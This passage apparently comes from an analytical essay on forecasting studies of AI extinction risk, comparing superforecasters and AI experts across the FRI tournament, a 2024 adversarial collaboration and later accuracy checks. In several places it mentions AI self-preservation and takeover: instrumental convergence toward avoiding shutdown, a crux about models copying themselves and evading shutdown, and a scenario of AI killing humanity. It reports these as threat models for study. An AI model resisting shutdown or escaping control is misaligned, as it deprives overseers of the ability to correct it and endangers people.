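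The most direct test is to ask forecasters how likely extinction is if AGI arrives, which FRI did in the survey. The 78 superforecasters who replied had given a median of 0.225% in the tournament for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070 in the economic sense, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

These figures are reasonably consistent. A 13% chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by a 1% chance of extinction if it arrives gives 0.13%, which leaves about 0.1% for futures where AGI comes later or never. So the superforecasters' overall estimate is low partly because they doubt that AGI will arrive by 2070. Alexander was too quick to assume they had accepted that it would. If they became certain of it, their estimate would more than quadruple, though only to 1%.

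FRI also asked them to assume transformative AI by 2070, with economic growth above 15%. AGI with that effect would not be sterile, yet the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was again 1%. The AI experts' median was 3%. This is the best reply to Mowshowitz that I know of. He may still say that the respondents had not really imagined such a world. But he can't explain the low forecasts just by saying that the superforecasters forgot to consider a transformed economy, because their forecast was still low when FRI told them to assume one.

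Mowshowitz gives a good reason to trust the forecasts less, but not to ignore them. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous a transformed world would be, and pointing out inconsistent growth forecasts can't settle that.

### One in a million by 2030

Thomas Kwa separately objected to the forecasts for 2030 in a post on the forum LessWrong. FRI sorted some forecasters into an "AI-concerned" and an "AI-skeptic" group, and the sceptics' median for an AI catastrophe before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Kwa argued that nobody can justify a probability that low without a very good reference class, meaning a large set of similar cases.

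The superforecasters as a whole were less extreme about a catastrophe, at 0.01%, but they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. That is a quarter of their figure for extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes by the same date. Forecasters have millions of years of evidence about asteroids but none about advanced AI, so they have to allow for the possibility that their whole picture of AI is wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that hers is wrong, and that the risk of extinction by 2030 is one in a thousand if so. That alone makes her total risk one in 100,000, ten times the superforecasters' median.

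Forecasters can also reach a tiny probability without a reference class, by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely events that must all happen before a deadline. The superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030. They would get to one in a million if they also thought a newly built AGI had a one in 10,000 chance of killing nearly everyone in the time left before then. I think that estimate is too confident, but not absurd.

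Kwa also suspected that forecasters were generally biased against outlandish answers, which might affect the headline figures for 2100. His main evidence came from the answers to a question about when humanity will go extinct. The AI-concerned group's median was the year 3500 and the sceptics' was the year 28,000, and apparently nobody gave a figure above five million years. Kwa thought it plausible that humanity could last a trillion years or more. Another reader pointed out that the question asked for the year by which extinction is 50% likely, so a small chance of lasting a trillion years would not affect the answer. But if the danger is mostly confined to the next few centuries, and we will probably survive them, that year should still be extremely far away.

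The two medians look very much like extrapolations of the yearly risk that forecasters expected this century. A constant yearly risk that makes extinction 50% likely by the year 28,000 implies a risk of about 0.2% by 2100. The same calculation for the year 3500 gives 3.6%. Both figures are close to the forecasts that tournament participants gave for this century. If the medians are extrapolations, the bias Kwa noticed is towards a future that resembles the present, and it would make forecasters too reluctant to predict either very long survival or early extinction.

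## What the follow-up studies found

If the superforecasters gave low estimates because they had barely thought about AI, more thought should have raised their estimates. In April and May 2023, shortly before Mowshowitz made his criticism, FRI had 22 people spend eight weeks on AI risk alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

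### Eighty hours on AI

Half of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to give estimates above 10%. FRI started looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the two medians don't show what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

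The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. In the tournament, participants who made only the minimum commitment had nine to 12 hours for AI.

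The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

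Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the political response to AI after GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error, but the sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

This counts against the simplest version of Mowshowitz's explanation. The sceptics spent about seven to nine times the tournament's minimum time on AI, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. In its post about the study, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that the sceptics tended to spend longer on each question than the other group and were more likely to meet deadlines.

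The sceptics also seem to have known the arguments they were rejecting. When FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. The sceptics mentioned the difficulty of aligning AI, the commercial pressure on developers to be careless, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But people can list the arguments for a view without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper understanding might take longer.

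A more serious limitation is that FRI selected sceptics who had already written good defences of a low estimate, and who were probably among the superforecasters least likely to change their minds. Mowshowitz's complaint applies best to people who had never examined their default assumption that the world will go on, and the study may have included few of them. The study also tested only his claim about time, since hourly pay gave participants a reason to put in the hours but not to get the probability of extinction right.

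More thought changed some answers, but not in the direction Mowshowitz would expect. FRI asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned participants gave a median of 37% after about ten minutes on the question. After about an hour on a later version, their median was 17%, lower than the estimate they gave without assuming any such events. Individual answers to the later version ranged from 6% to 90%. Quick forecasts about AI look unreliable, but these results don't suggest that longer consideration generally makes people more worried.

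### What would change their minds

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all to be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

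The crux that most reduced the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with two participants they call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (from the concerned group).

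| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Combining the two gives about 22%, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6.

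The best crux from two months of work would therefore narrow a gap of nearly 23 percentage points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or about 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Even this small convergence depends on evaluators not finding the abilities, since finding them would leave Blake and Yael further apart.

Part of the reason is that, to be consistent, someone who is nearly certain must expect to stay nearly certain. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate accounts for the full 0.1%.

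The groups also disagreed about whom to believe. For each group, the most informative question due to be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster from the XPT put the risk of AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. Such changes of mind could bring the groups closer, but both groups thought them unlikely. Without them the concerned group would become more worried, so on balance the answer would probably widen the gap.

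This could reflect more than loyalty, since participants may have thought that if people whose reasoning they trust changed their minds, there would probably be good new evidence. But it makes the dispute hard to resolve by discussion, because each group discounts the other's judgement before hearing its arguments.

The sceptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group on FRI's questions about AI coding (70% against 65%) and about AI solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%), so they were not simply more doubtful about AI's abilities in the near future. They gave much lower probabilities to signs of danger, such as the METR finding (1% against 25%).

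### Powerful AI in a slow world

Mowshowitz had complained that the superforecasters expected AGI and then forecast a future in which it changed very little. After eight weeks on the subject, the sceptics still held a similar view. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. Yet the sceptics gave only a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, against 43% for the concerned group. The highest forecast of such growth among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

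The sceptics had reasons for expecting so little growth. They expected that AI still couldn't do some important tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. These may be bad reasons, but they show that the sceptics had thought about the question.

Neither group treated rapid economic growth as a simple warning sign. Ten of the 22 participants said that growth above 15% would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence of dangerously capable AI, and others as evidence that people had learned to control it. Persuading a sceptic to expect growth this fast would therefore not necessarily raise their estimate of the risk.

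FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Mowshowitz, in *AI #55* (2024), wrote that people who gave 2450 after reflection were "not serious people", and that he would regard their other opinions as irrelevant. Ted Sanders, one of the sceptics, objected in the comments that the question set a much higher bar, requiring AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. Sanders listed things that could prevent this, including slower progress, successful alignment, regulation and destructive wars.

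Mowshowitz revised the passage and accepted that the wording made the answers more reasonable, although he still thought "never" would make more sense than 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics had answered "never". According to Sanders, FRI didn't ask the question again, so nobody can say whether the discussions affected this view.

The two groups' forecasts are closer when the question covers more time and more kinds of disaster. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked whether AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being to below four out of ten.

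| When a bad outcome first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the periods need not add up to the total.)

The sceptics' 30% in the bottom row is 250 times their 0.12%, but most of the increase comes from counting less extreme disasters. Counting those raises their estimate to 7.6% before 2100, and the extra nine centuries multiply this by only about four. The sceptics might still think that AI is very unlikely ever to kill everyone, so the bottom row doesn't show that the groups agree about the danger and differ only about when it will arrive.

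Still, 7.6% within the century is a substantial risk, and several sceptics described their own estimates as worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The groups' median forecasts for deaths on that scale within a five-year period before 2100 were close to those figures, at 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. As in the tournament, the groups did not disagree mainly about whether a few people would survive.

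### A different explanation

After the 2024 study, Mowshowitz could no longer explain the superforecasters' skepticism by a lack of time alone. He argued that putting people into experiments like this does not lead to sane thinking about transformative futures, and "actively interferes with that ability". That fits the results, but it is much harder to test than his earlier explanation. If he treats superforecasters' remaining unconvinced after 80 hours on AI as evidence that the format obstructs thought, it isn't clear what result from such a study would count against him. His claim would have better support if similar people, chosen without regard to their views, became much more worried when they studied AI in some other way.

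Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI, blamed the choice of experts. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky guessed that the sceptics had asked how an AI could kill everyone and got an evasive answer. MIRI would have said that an AI need not hunt down the survivors, because the waste heat from enough self-replicating, fusion-powered factories would kill them. Yudkowsky thought people in Open Philanthropy's circle avoided this answer because it had once sounded too outlandish.

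Yudkowsky admitted he did not know what had happened, and the participants' comments only partly support the guess. One concerned participant repeated Yudkowsky's well-known line that an AI could use the atoms people are made of for something else. Another said that misaligned systems might kill everyone through the side effects of huge infrastructure projects. So the sceptics did hear this kind of argument, though perhaps not in the form MIRI would have given it. MIRI tried its own pilot with FRI's software, but Yudkowsky says it failed because the interface was difficult and MIRI had no staff to work on it full time.

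Mowshowitz also defended the concerned group for not moving towards the sceptics. He argued that people who can predict that a discussion will shift their views in a certain direction should shift beforehand, so if the arguments turn out about as convincing as they expected, they should stay where they are. This is correct, but it applies equally to the sceptics, whose failure to move is not by itself a sign that they were thinking badly.

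### Who foresaw AI progress?

The forecasts can be checked against events, regardless of anyone's opinion of the discussion. In July 2023, commentators were already pointing to early misses on GPT-4's training cost and the Turing test. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published an analysis that September. The table shows FRI's figures for the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

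| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

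The experts gave these four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are far from independent. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' picture of AI progress by between two and four to one, whereas four independent results would favour it by about 65 to one. The smaller ratio still supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that the superforecasters were too quick to assume that things would carry on as before.

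On the climate questions, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Different experts answered in each field, so the climate results don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, but they do suggest caution about generally trusting experts' optimism about their own technology.

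The superforecasters may since have become less cautious about some kinds of AI progress. In 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its February 2026 results include forecasts of when AI will beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting ability. The superforecasters' median was 2028, ahead of the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that this is less bullish than it sounds, since many respondents thought the benchmark favoured AI and that beating it would mean little. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter.)

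One of the panel's questions described a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first presented the answer, 23%, as a probability. According to a reader's comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI later corrected this to say that the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. Like reciprocal scoring in the XPT, the question asked for a forecast of other people's answers, which is not the same as a forecast of the event.

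### From short-run accuracy to extinction

The experts' advantage on AI did not make them more accurate overall. On the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

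Individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored forecasters who expected continuity. Such forecasters can score well for years and still be badly wrong about an event that breaks the pattern.

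The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts equally against dismissing the low estimates as the work of bad forecasters and against deferring to them as the work of good ones.

The test could have missed a modest relationship. Even if all 169 participants were included, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Participants also answered different sets of questions, and luck on a few of them would make good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a general accuracy score may be a poor measure of how well someone understands it.

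The difference in time horizon also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a major comparison of superforecasters with other people in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite work by Tetlock and others on forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In that work, experts did better than simple extrapolation from base rates on at least some types of question, but they were much less accurate than on two-year forecasts.

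The questions due in 2030 will test the forecasts over a longer period, and one of them could be unusually informative. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

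Even if the experts proved clearly right on that question, much of the dispute would remain. In the 2024 study, the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their final estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.
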